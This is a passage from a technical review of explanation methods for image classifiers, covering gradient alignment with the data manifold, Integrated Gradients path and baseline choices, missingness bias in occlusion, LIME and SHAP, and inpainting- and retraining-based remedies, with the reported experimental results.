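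Nobody knows the tangent space of real photographs, so the researchers built data sets for which they could compute or estimate it. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose second half, the decoder, can generate new images from a few numbers called latent coordinates. In one data set, a decoder with ten latent coordinates generated handwritten digits of 32 by 32 pixels. The decoder's derivatives give the ten tangent directions at each digit exactly.

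A random vector has a ratio of about 0.1 on these digits. The gradients of an ordinary network averaged 0.31, so roughly nine tenths of their squared length was in directions off the manifold. Multiplying the gradient by the image, another common attribution method, raised the average to 0.40. Integrated Gradients also had a higher ratio than the plain gradient on all six data sets, which included CIFAR-10 and two collections of medical images. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds directions off the manifold but none along it, the ratio fell for every method.

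The part of an attribution along the manifold was also easier to read. For an image of a 3, it gave negative scores to the regions that would complete an 8, while the part across the manifold consisted of scattered spots. Participants in a user study judged the part along the manifold to be more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never preferred the other part. When they compared two whole attributions for the same digit, they chose the one with the higher ratio 315 times and the other 143 times.

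These judgements concern plausibility. Bordt and colleagues accept that lying along the manifold is not sufficient for an explanation, because a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured but has nothing to do with the classifier. They consider it necessary, however, and hold that the part across the manifold is no explanation even if the classifier responds to it strongly. For $g$, keeping only the part of the gradient along the manifold turns $(1, 10)$ into $(1, 0)$, the gradient of $f$. This correctly explains why $g$ scores real pictures as it does, but it does not predict the effect of a faulty sensor that sets $x_2$ to 0.5, which would raise $g$ by 5 and leave $f$ unchanged.

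High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier's gradients lie along the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients along the manifold for nearly half of all inputs and at right angles to it for nearly all the rest. In their experiments with digits, gradients lined up with the manifold early in training, then became less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely.

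### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training prevents this drift. It trains a network on images altered to fool it, together with their correct labels. On the generated digits, the gradients of a network trained this way averaged 0.68 in the tangent space, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary network. Researchers had already noticed that the gradients of such networks look more like the objects in the picture.

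Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this by relating the direction of the gradient to the classifier's sensitivity to noise. Add faint random noise $u$ to an image, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every colour value. The score changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, and the average of its square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If the noise contains only directions that leave the manifold, the average is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$, where $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ is the part of the gradient across the manifold. Dividing one by the other gives

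$$\frac{\text{response to noise off the manifold}}{\text{response to all noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

For faint noise, a classifier therefore does not respond to changes off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. The ratio is $100/101$ for $g$ and 0 for $f$.

This still leaves the question of why training for robustness, which treats all directions alike, should quieten the directions off the manifold in particular. One common form of it penalises the squared length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

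$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

The network needs some slope along the manifold to tell classes apart, so shrinking that slope reduces accuracy, while shrinking the slope across the manifold does not. The functions $x_1 + b\,x_2$ all fit the data equally well, but the penalty, $\lambda(1 + b^2)$, is smallest at $b = 0$, so it favors $f$ over $g$. Srinivas and colleagues describe the extension of this argument to deep networks as a hypothesis that is supported by experiments but not rigorously proved.

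In their experiments on CIFAR-10, strengthening such training at first made the networks less sensitive to noise off the manifold but barely changed their sensitivity along it. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most readable at intermediate strengths. The researchers measured readability by comparing each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more probable.

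Even ideal gradients have limits as explanations. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier do not highlight any part of the image that carries no information about the class. But in a dataset with many varied classes, the background usually carries some information about the class, so the gradient may highlight the entire image.

Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that training networks directly to have gradients that people find meaningful made the networks harder to fool.

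In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) applied nine attribution methods to 12 ImageNet networks: five designs with ordinary training, the same five with adversarial training, and two trained on both ordinary and altered images. Adversarial training made the maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP more likely to single out the object that people had marked. It did not significantly change how well Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE and similar methods located the object.

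Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.15% to 56.25%, and the other four designs lost between 11 and 21 percentage points. The two networks with mixed training avoided this loss, reaching about 77%. Their maps located objects better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50 but less well than those of the adversarially trained one.

The measure that improved was agreement with boxes drawn by people, so the study is stronger evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. Nourelahi and colleagues also ran deletion tests, but found that the scores mostly followed how confident each network was, regardless of the map. Retraining also replaces the classifier, so a clear map of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision by the ordinary one.

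### What the path can change

Path methods leave the classifier alone and change the route along which they collect gradients. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any smooth path from the baseline $\gamma(0) = x'$ to the image $\gamma(1) = x$. Pixel $i$ receives

$$\Phi_i(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

where $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the rate at which the pixel's value changes along the path. On a straight line this rate is always $x_i - x'_i$, and the formula becomes Integrated Gradients. Adding up all the pixels and applying the chain rule gives

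$$\sum_i \Phi_i(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \nabla f_c\big(\gamma(t)\big)\cdot\gamma'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} f_c\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,dt = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

This property is called completeness, and it holds for every path because the total attribution depends only on the endpoints. Switching to another path with the same endpoints can only redistribute attribution among the pixels.

Kavak and Wachinger illustrate this redistribution with the function $x_1 x_2$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The straight path attributes ½ to each input. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because raising $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is 0. If the inputs don't interact, meaning the function is a sum of separate functions of each input, all paths give the same attributions.

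Both $f$ and $g$ in the two-pixel example are sums of this kind, so every path from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ gives the second pixel an attribution of $-10$ for $g$, no matter how much of the path follows the data. Removing that attribution requires a different baseline.

Another drawback of the usual black baseline is that a pixel that is black in the photograph gets no credit, even if the classifier relies on it, because the pixel never changes along a straight line from black. Kavak and Wachinger saw this clearly in maps for dark objects such as a ski mask. A path that brightens such a pixel and darkens it again can give it some credit.

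Other baselines don't always help. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well maps agreed with regions marked by people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For an ImageNet network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 with the average of two random ones. For a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, black scored higher, with 0.833 against 0.791 for random.

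### Paths that stay closer to natural images

Kapishnikov and colleagues mainly wanted to remove the specks that Integrated Gradients scatters over irrelevant parts of a picture. They found that gradients can stay large along stretches of the straight line where the classifier's output barely changes. These gradients often point in similar directions, so they accumulate along the line instead of cancelling out as they should.

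Guided Integrated Gradients chooses a new path for each image. At every step it computes the gradient, selects the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest derivatives, and moves only those towards their final values, so pixels to which the output is very sensitive tend to change late. The path doesn't follow the manifold, since its intermediate images have some pixels at their final values and others still black. Researchers can limit how far the path goes out of distribution by making it pass through anchors, which are fixed points on the straight line.

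Without anchors, the method's agreement with human markings on ImageNet was 0.712, compared with 0.655 for the straight-line path. On the retina photographs it was 0.619, compared with 0.833 for the straight-line path and 0.643 for a simple edge detector that does not use the classifier. With 20 anchors, the method scored higher than the straight-line path on both datasets, with 0.696 on ImageNet and 0.863 on the retina photographs.

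Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, do try to follow the manifold. They train a VAE on the images and look for a path $z(t)$ through its latent coordinates. If $G$ is the decoder, the length of the resulting path through pixel space is

$$L = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt}\, G\big(z(t)\big) \right\| dt$$

The shortest such path, called a geodesic, runs through pictures the decoder can produce. In one example, the area around a dog's nose appears first, and the rest of the dog gradually forms around it.

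They reported much better scores for the new method than for Integrated Gradients on photographs of pets and flowers. One of their measures, infidelity, is how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the input changes, so lower is better. It fell from 7.65 to 1.86 on the pet photographs. The maps were also harder to distort by altering the image, though the alterations were aimed at Integrated Gradients, which gave the new method an advantage.

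Two features of the experiment limit how far these results apply to ordinary classifiers. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions of the photographs, so the classifiers had learned from the same kind of picture that lies along the path. They also added plain black and white pictures to the VAE's training data, because it couldn't otherwise reproduce the baselines. The path therefore stays on a manifold that they had extended to include blank pictures, even though no series of natural photographs leads from a black picture to a dog.

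More recent methods get their paths from large image generators. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture by removing a little at a time, and a flow model learns a velocity at each point of pixel space that carries noise to pictures. Running either model backwards from a photograph produces a noise image, which serves as the baseline, and the intermediate images form a curved path.

Kavak and Wachinger found problems in several of these methods. The published algorithm for DDPath averages gradients without multiplying them by the steps of the path, so it violates completeness. For $f(x) = x$ between 0 and ½, it returns 1 instead of ½. DiffIG steers its paths with a predictor trained on essentially the same score that its developers use to evaluate the method. Without steering, DiffIG still achieved 96% to 99% of the best score, so most of the benefit probably comes from averaging many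 random paths.

Methods based on optimal transport have a different weakness. Optimal transport pairs images of static with photographs so that the average squared distance between paired images is as small as possible. The shortest path from each image of static to its photograph is a straight line, so an exact version of such a method would be Integrated Gradients with an unusual baseline.

### Separating the baseline from the path

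Switching from Integrated Gradients to a generated path changes both the baseline and the route, so a better score doesn't reveal which of them helped. Kavak and Wachinger separate the two by writing any path as a straight line plus a deviation $\xi$:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi(t), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0$$

They then tested four hypotheses:

- Learned curves are unnecessary, so a straight line between the same endpoints does as well.
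- An image doesn't need the static that the generator derives from it, and another image's static will do.
- The generator is unnecessary, because fresh random noise on a straight line does as well.
- With equal computation, averaging over several noise baselines works better than averaging over several paths from one baseline.

For the generated paths, they used the flow model PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI. They explained correct predictions by two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 photographs of pets and 1,020 photographs of flowers. Nine measures covered faithfulness, agreement with human markings, and whether the map changed when they asked about a different class. The flower photographs had no markings to compare with, which left 48 comparisons for each hypothesis and generator. The table shows how often a statistical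 test favoured the simpler option, found no difference, or favoured the more elaborate one.

| Simpler option against more elaborate one | PixelDiT | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against learned curve | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Another image's static against the image's own | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Fresh noise and straight line against full generated path | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

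The evidence against learned curves is strong for the diffusion model and weaker for PixelDiT. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that curves bring no consistent gain, but on the five faithfulness measures, PixelDiT's curve won 11 of 30 comparisons with the straight line and lost none. The straight line made up for this in the other categories. When fresh noise also replaced the generator's static, the straight line won 12 of the same 30 comparisons against the full PixelDiT path and lost 5.

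The evidence against matching each image with its own static is more consistent. Giving each image the static from a different image improved the deletion score for every combination of data set, classifier and generator.

To test the last hypothesis, they averaged over straight paths from 16 separate noise images, used as baselines, and compared the result with that from 16 paths starting at a single noise image, along which each pixel changed at its own random rate. Averaging over baselines did better in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in one. The next table gives average results for deletion, where lower is better, and insertion, where higher is better. Insertion adds pixels back to a blank image in order of their attribution scores.

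| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Black baseline, Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Real photographs as baselines, straight lines | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One noise baseline, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One noise baseline, 16 random paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
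| 16 noise baselines, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The noise baseline scores 0.090 by collecting gradients along 16 lines, while each generated result uses one path, so the gap between them overstates the advantage of noise. With one path each, noise still scores best at 0.127, compared with 0.136 for PixelDiT and 0.156 for the diffusion model. The noise baseline also needs no generator.

The best-performing baseline is far from the manifold. Kavak and Wachinger draw each colour value from a normal distribution and clip it to the permitted range, which sets about a third of the values to the minimum or maximum. The images along the path from this baseline to the photograph show the photograph under noise that gradually fades. Baselines that were photographs, and so in distribution, had a worse deletion score than a single image of noise. If leaving the manifold ruined path methods, the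 photographs should have scored better.

But deletion tests also give the classifier off-manifold images, so they may not detect the damage. They may even favour noise baselines, because the tests replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey, and the noise baselines also average to mid-grey. A map computed from a black baseline measures absence against a different colour from the one used in the test.

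This can't be the whole explanation, because the 16 noise baselines also did better on measures that remove no pixels. The highest-scoring pixel lay on the marked object in 85% of cases, versus 71% with a black baseline, and the maps for two different classes were less alike. But these measures don't test whether a map reflects what the classifier used.

Kavak and Wachinger did not test methods that work in a VAE's latent space, including Manifold Integrated Gradients. It is still an open question how much of that method's reported improvement comes from its curved path and how much comes from training the classifier on the decoder's images.

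## Explanations built by removing pixels

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP compare a classifier's output with and without parts of a picture. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of numbers as input, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with others. Premise 3 holds for these methods if the replacement pixels create pictures that training did not prepare the classifier for, and if the classifier's responses to those pictures change the explanation map.

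### What each fill puts in front of the classifier

The usual reason for filling removed pixels with black is that a value of zero adds nothing to a simple model's output. Jain, Salman and colleagues point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that the choice is still arbitrary if the model contains additive constants or if only part of the picture turns black. Many programs subtract the average colour before running the classifier, which makes grey the zero value. Yi, Kim and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) that a grey pixel means the colour grey, not "no information". The black background of MNIST images is a natural blank value, but ImageNet has no equivalent.

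Agarwal and Nguyen give an example in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. A classifier assigned a probability of 0.832 to the correct class for a photograph of a freight car. With a grey square over part of the car, the probability was 0.391. When LIME greyed out superpixels in the background and left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003. If we took these numbers at face value, we would conclude that the background matters more to the classifier than the car.

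They also compared four ways of filling in removed pixels, using 1,000 photographs of birds. They cut out each bird along its outline, filled the gap, and ran an Inception-v3 classifier on the result. One of the four was inpainting with DeepFill, a network trained to complete pictures with missing regions.

| Fill | What the altered picture contains | Still classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
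| None | The bird | 92.3 |
| Blur | The bird's rough shape and colours | 26.4 |
| Grey | A grey silhouette of the bird | 13.3 |
| Inpainting | Invented scenery | 8.9 |
| Noise | A bird-shaped patch of static | 4.4 |

Blurring leaves evidence behind. Blurring the entire picture still left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32 across 2,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.001 for random guessing. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that blurred and greyed-out birds remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but by these figures that is true only of blur; for grey the ratio is 1.5. Noise gives the lowest accuracy, although the bird's outline is still visible in it. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the fill removed the evidence or that it disrupted the classifier, and this experiment doesn't show which.

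Yi and colleagues show that the disruption can have the larger effect. For a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, a standard network gave the correct class a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random values from a Gaussian distribution lowered the probability to 0.19, and replacing part of the background in the same way lowered it to 0.16.

### Missingness bias in ResNets and vision transformers

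Jain and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They blacked out more and more patches and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards a few classes that resemble a grid of black squares, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". It labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new labels had little to do with what remained visible. The researchers call this missingness bias, meaning errors caused by the fill rather than by the loss of what it covers.

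Predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. The result was much the same whether the patches were filled with the average colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour per pixel. Three other convolutional designs also gave similar results. The bias was smaller with very large patches and with blur, though blur hides less.

A vision transformer allows something closer to true removal. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each one into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers removed a region by leaving out its tokens. Their transformer, ViT-S, kept its original label for much longer than the ResNet-50, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. ViT-S also did better than the ResNet-50 with blacked-out patches,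 so part of the advantage comes from the architecture and part from dropping tokens.

The paper also includes a similar comparison on 21,634 photographs containing people from MS-COCO, a collection with several labelled objects per picture. Blacking out the people often changed which other objects the ResNet predicted, while dropping the corresponding tokens changed the transformer's predictions less.

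Transformers are normally trained on complete sets of tokens, so inputs with missing tokens are out of distribution too. Jain and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a second ViT-S with half the tokens missing at random. It responded to removal almost identically to the first, whereas comparable training greatly changed how a ResNet-50 responded. Dropping tokens still has limits. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the network can still use the shape of the gap. Removing a region that covers only part of a patch means removing the whole patch. The method also can't be used to explain a ResNet.

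The bias carries over to saliency maps. The researchers computed LIME maps for the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, using every combination of red, green and blue at minimum or maximum. When they compared the highest-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours, the maps agreed hardly more than random ones. They also blacked out the top patches of each map to see how fast the label changed. The ResNet's own LIME maps did no better than random maps, although this check suffers from the same bias. For the ViT-S, its own maps did best, followed by those of a second ViT-S trained from a different random start. This result is evidence that the ViT-S maps are faithful. Their consistency across fill colours is not, because the ViT-S doesn't use a fill colour.

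Premise 3 is thus well supported for convolutional networks with a constant fill colour. With vision transformers the problem is much smaller.

### Two features that are always equal

A better fill might seem to be all that is missing, but people disagree about what a perfect fill would be. The disagreement shows up in an example with two features. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Compare two models:

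$$f = x_1 \qquad\qquad h = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

On every input that can occur, $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, so the models give the same output whatever the number $c$. We want the Shapley values at $(1, 1)$. With two features, the first one receives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

and the second receives the same with the roles exchanged. Here $v(S)$ is the output averaged over the values that stand in for the missing features.

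One way to fill in a missing feature is to draw it from its own distribution, ignoring the features that are present. To find $v(\{1\})$ for $h$, we keep $x_1 = 1$ and let $x_2$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average of $h(1,1) = 1$ and $h(1,-1) = 1 + 2c$ is $1 + c$. Similarly, $v(\{2\})$ is the average of $h(1,1) = 1$ and $h(-1,1) = -1-2c$, which is $-c$. The other way is to draw the missing feature from its conditional distribution, given the features that are present. Here that means copying the present feature, so every input is a real one.

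| Fill and model | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own distribution, $f$ | $0$ | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| Own distribution, $h$ | $0$ | $1+c$ | $-c$ | $1$ | $(1+c,\ -c)$ |
| Conditional, $f$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12)$ |
| Conditional, $h$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12)$ |

With $c = 10$, the first method gives $(11, -10)$ for a model that matches $f$ on every real input. Those scores depend entirely on the inputs $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which never occur. The second method avoids such inputs, but it gives $x_2$ half the credit for the output of $f$, even though $x_2$ does not appear in $f$.

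Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the first method, using the same example with values 0 and 1. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output, and distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers someone feeds into the machine. In the world, $x_1$ and $x_2$ may be inseparable, but anyone can type in $(1,-1)$ and see what happens. To learn what an input does, we should set it by hand and leave the others distributed as usual. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks such an intervention, this gives

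$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the missing features. The right-hand side is the first method's fill. Janzing and colleagues regard credit for an unused input as a plain error. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional distribution and used the unconditional one as an approximation; on this view the approximation was right and the definition wrong.

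Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional method. One of their arguments is that filling from the unconditional distribution makes it easy to hide discrimination. In the example, setting $c = -1$ turns $h$ into $x_2$, and the unconditional scores become $(0, 1)$. If $x_1$ records a person's sex and $x_2$ is a perfect stand-in for it, the model then appears not to use sex at all. They tested this on census records with a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. After further training that penalised dependence on sex, the network made the same predictions as before for 98.5% of the data. The average score for sex dropped to zero with unconditional filling but stayed similar to the original network's with conditional filling.

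Their other main argument is that filling in removed features without regard to the visible ones can produce what a model is meant to detect. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features follow the opposite value, so a correct explanation of why such a point is unusual should name those five. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. Shapley values from unconditional filling failed to rank the five features on top in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest, because mixing features from different points created new outliers that the detector flagged. Conditional filling led to far fewer mistakes.

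Janzing and colleagues want to know what the program does with each input, whereas Frye and colleagues want to know what information the predictions depend on. For Janzing and colleagues, a score of zero for sex is therefore correct if the program never reads that field. Frye and colleagues prove that for an ideal classifier the conditional value $v(S)$ becomes $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the visible features. They count this as an advantage, but it means that the scores then describe the data rather than anything particular to the classifier.

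Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so many of its features are nearly equal. Filling regions from unrelated photographs would produce collages, so the choice of replacement pixels matters more for images than the equivalent choice does for most tables of data. People may still find the unrealistic option easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value and rated one that draws every missing feature separately as the clearest, although it departs furthest from real data. Their ratings concern plausibility and don't establish which scores are faithful.

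Occlusion makes the dilemma worse. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a single term of the Shapley formula, the one in which a region joins all the others. For the two equal features, conditional filling uses the visible one to restore the hidden one, so the first feature's score is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) = 0$. The second feature also scores zero, even though the model's output depends only on these two features.

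### Inpainting the removed region

Conditional filling for photographs requires a model that can generate plausible content for the gap. Agarwal and Nguyen used the inpainting model DeepFill in three attribution methods: a sliding square of 29 by 29 pixels, LIME, and a search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. They tested ResNet-50 classifiers on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. They reported that the maps made with inpainting were at least as accurate as those from the original methods on three common measures, and less sensitive to settings such as the size of the square.

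DeepFill worked when it had to replace an object with background. When the researchers kept a bird and used DeepFill to generate a new background, it painted feathers and beaks into the scenery because it had never learned that task. This matters for LIME and SHAP because many of the images they use keep only part of the object, and the inpainter has to fill in the rest.

A single inpainted picture also shows just one of many things that could have been there. Yi and colleagues therefore trained a network to propose several versions of each patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the 24 by 24 pixels around it, and averaged the classifier's probabilities over them. The score for patch $i$ and class $c$ is

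$$\log \frac{p_c(x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_c\big(x_{\setminus i}, \tilde x_i^{(n)}\big)}$$

where $\tilde x_i^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th proposal. A positive score means that the patch supports the class. For a parachute that the classifier had called a balloon, the orange fabric scored positive and the ropes negative. With these fills, replacing background in the ptarmigan photograph no longer changed the prediction much, and the map settled on the bird.

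Yi and colleagues state that a patch gets a high score only if it is both relevant and hard to predict from its surroundings, which is why they use patches instead of single pixels. A predictable patch gets a low score even if the classifier relies on it heavily, as with the two equal features.

Better generators make this problem worse. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) replaces DeepFill with LaMa, a more recent inpainter, and finds that modern inpainters can reconstruct a removed feature with the help of traces around the edge of the gap. Its method, LILI, enlarges each gap so that neighbouring superpixels overlap and the traces are removed too. The paper reports that LILI produces better explanations than ordinary LIME or Agarwal and Nguyen's version. However, the larger gap makes the score less precise, because the score also reflects the loss of pixels just outside the superpixel.

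Generators can also add evidence for a different label. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint regions to match the classifier's second-choice label. The paper leaves out some of ImageNet's finer classes because the generator cannot draw them. The paper also limits repainting to half of the picture, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object.

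*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes inpainted pictures as staying within the distribution, and lists medical studies that replace tumours or lesions with healthy-looking tissue. Qiu and colleagues dispute that inpainted pictures stay within the distribution in general. A picture can look natural to a person and still differ from anything in the training set, and the classifier responds to the invented content as well as to the missing content. Inpainting fixes the most obvious fault of grey squares, but the resulting map depends on both the inpainting network and the classifier, and either could cause a wrong score.

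### Weighting altered pictures by familiarity

Qiu and colleagues keep the crude fills but reduce the influence of the strangest pictures. They give each altered picture $P$ an "inlier score" between 0 and 1 and multiply the classifier's probability by that score. They rejected the simpler idea of discarding every picture beyond some threshold, because users would find the threshold hard to set and all the remaining pictures would count equally.

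The score comes from a network's last hidden layer. Let $m(P)$ be the highest cosine similarity between the picture's position in that layer and the direction of any class. The researchers compare it with the values for the original picture $x$ and for the same picture entirely covered in grey:

$$s(P) = \frac{m(P) - m(\text{grey})}{m(x) - m(\text{grey})}$$

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. If the similarity is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for grey and 0.5 for the altered picture, the score is 0.5, and a probability of 90% counts as 45%. The method works with RISE, occlusion and LIME. The published version, *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), reports better results than the unweighted methods in most cases, both on computed measures and in tests with people.

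Since the score never exceeds 1, multiplying by it can only lower a probability. That helps if the classifier is too confident about strange pictures, the problem Qiu and colleagues set out to solve. The ptarmigan and the freight car show the opposite error, where the fill makes the probability too low. If occlusion used the product directly, then for a grey square on irrelevant background, the multiplication would lower the second term of $p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus R})$ even further and make the background look more important. The similarity can also fall because the mask hides the object, even when the rest of the picture looks natural, so the score partly measures whether something recognisable is still in view.

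### Training on pictures with parts missing

Another approach is to train the model on altered inputs so that they are no longer out of distribution. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes the most careful argument for this, but its experiments all use text, not images.

They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the features is what caused the output to fall. They therefore reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether the fall came from missing information or from a strange input. Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data. Its response to such inputs depends largely on its random starting weights and on choices its designers made for other reasons.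 They call explanations based on these responses "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their simplest case is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, someone replaces the word with a special mask token and compares the two outputs. The training data never contained the mask token, so one of those outputs has no basis in the data. Carter and colleagues' results suggest that the same objection applies to image classifiers, since two networks that differed only in their random initialization responded very differently to the same masked photographs.

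The remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Hase and colleagues tried it with BERT, a language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed words from test sentences, accuracy was up to 22.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. Across six text collections, accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average.

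They also compared ways of removing words from ordinary models. The two best were hiding words from the model's attention layers and replacing them with the mask token. Averaging over plausible words proposed by another language model, the text counterpart of inpainting, was often more than 10 points worse. This doesn't prove that the generated texts were less familiar to the model, because a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by changing what a sentence means.

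Training of this kind also amounts to choosing conditional filling in the Shapley dilemma. If the choice of what to hide doesn't depend on the picture, the usual training objective is smallest when the network's output for a partly hidden picture equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the same quantity Frye and colleagues derived for conditional filling. In the example with two equal features, a network trained this way learns to use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is missing. Its Shapley values are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and this time they are correct, because the new network uses both features, while the original model $f$ used only one.

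Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on images with half their patches blacked out no longer showed much missingness bias, and its LIME maps were now clearly better than random ones. But they warn that conclusions about the retrained network may not hold for the original, which is the main objection to retraining. The objection applies fully when somebody has to explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made, but not when people go on to use the retrained network, as Hase and colleagues intend.

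### Adapting a classifier so that removal is harmless

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) try to stay close to the existing classifier. They illustrate the problem with a classifier of cows and camels. Its label for a camel shouldn't depend on the sky, but painting the sky a uniform colour may change the label because the picture is now unusual. They want a classifier whose label stays the same when irrelevant regions are removed, though not necessarily when the camel is removed.

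Their explanation of a picture is the smallest set of pixels that preserves the output. If the mask $m$ is 1 for pixels that stay and 0 for pixels that go, and $q$ is a random fill, the method looks for the mask with the fewest ones that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_q\,\big\| p\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot q\big) - p(x) \big\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

The procedure, called DiET, starts with a copy of the original classifier and alternates between two steps. One step shrinks the masks for all the training pictures. The other adjusts the copy so that its outputs on masked pictures match its outputs on whole pictures, while its outputs on whole pictures stay close to the original classifier's.

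Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on two image datasets in which they knew the region an explanation should highlight. One contained digits on a coloured background among smaller distracting digits. The other contained chest X-rays, with a faint patch of noise added to those of healthy patients. The classifier relied entirely on that patch, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patch to the pneumonia X-rays. The first two columns below give the overlap between each method's top pixels and the correct region, where 1 is a perfect match.

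| Method | Digits | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
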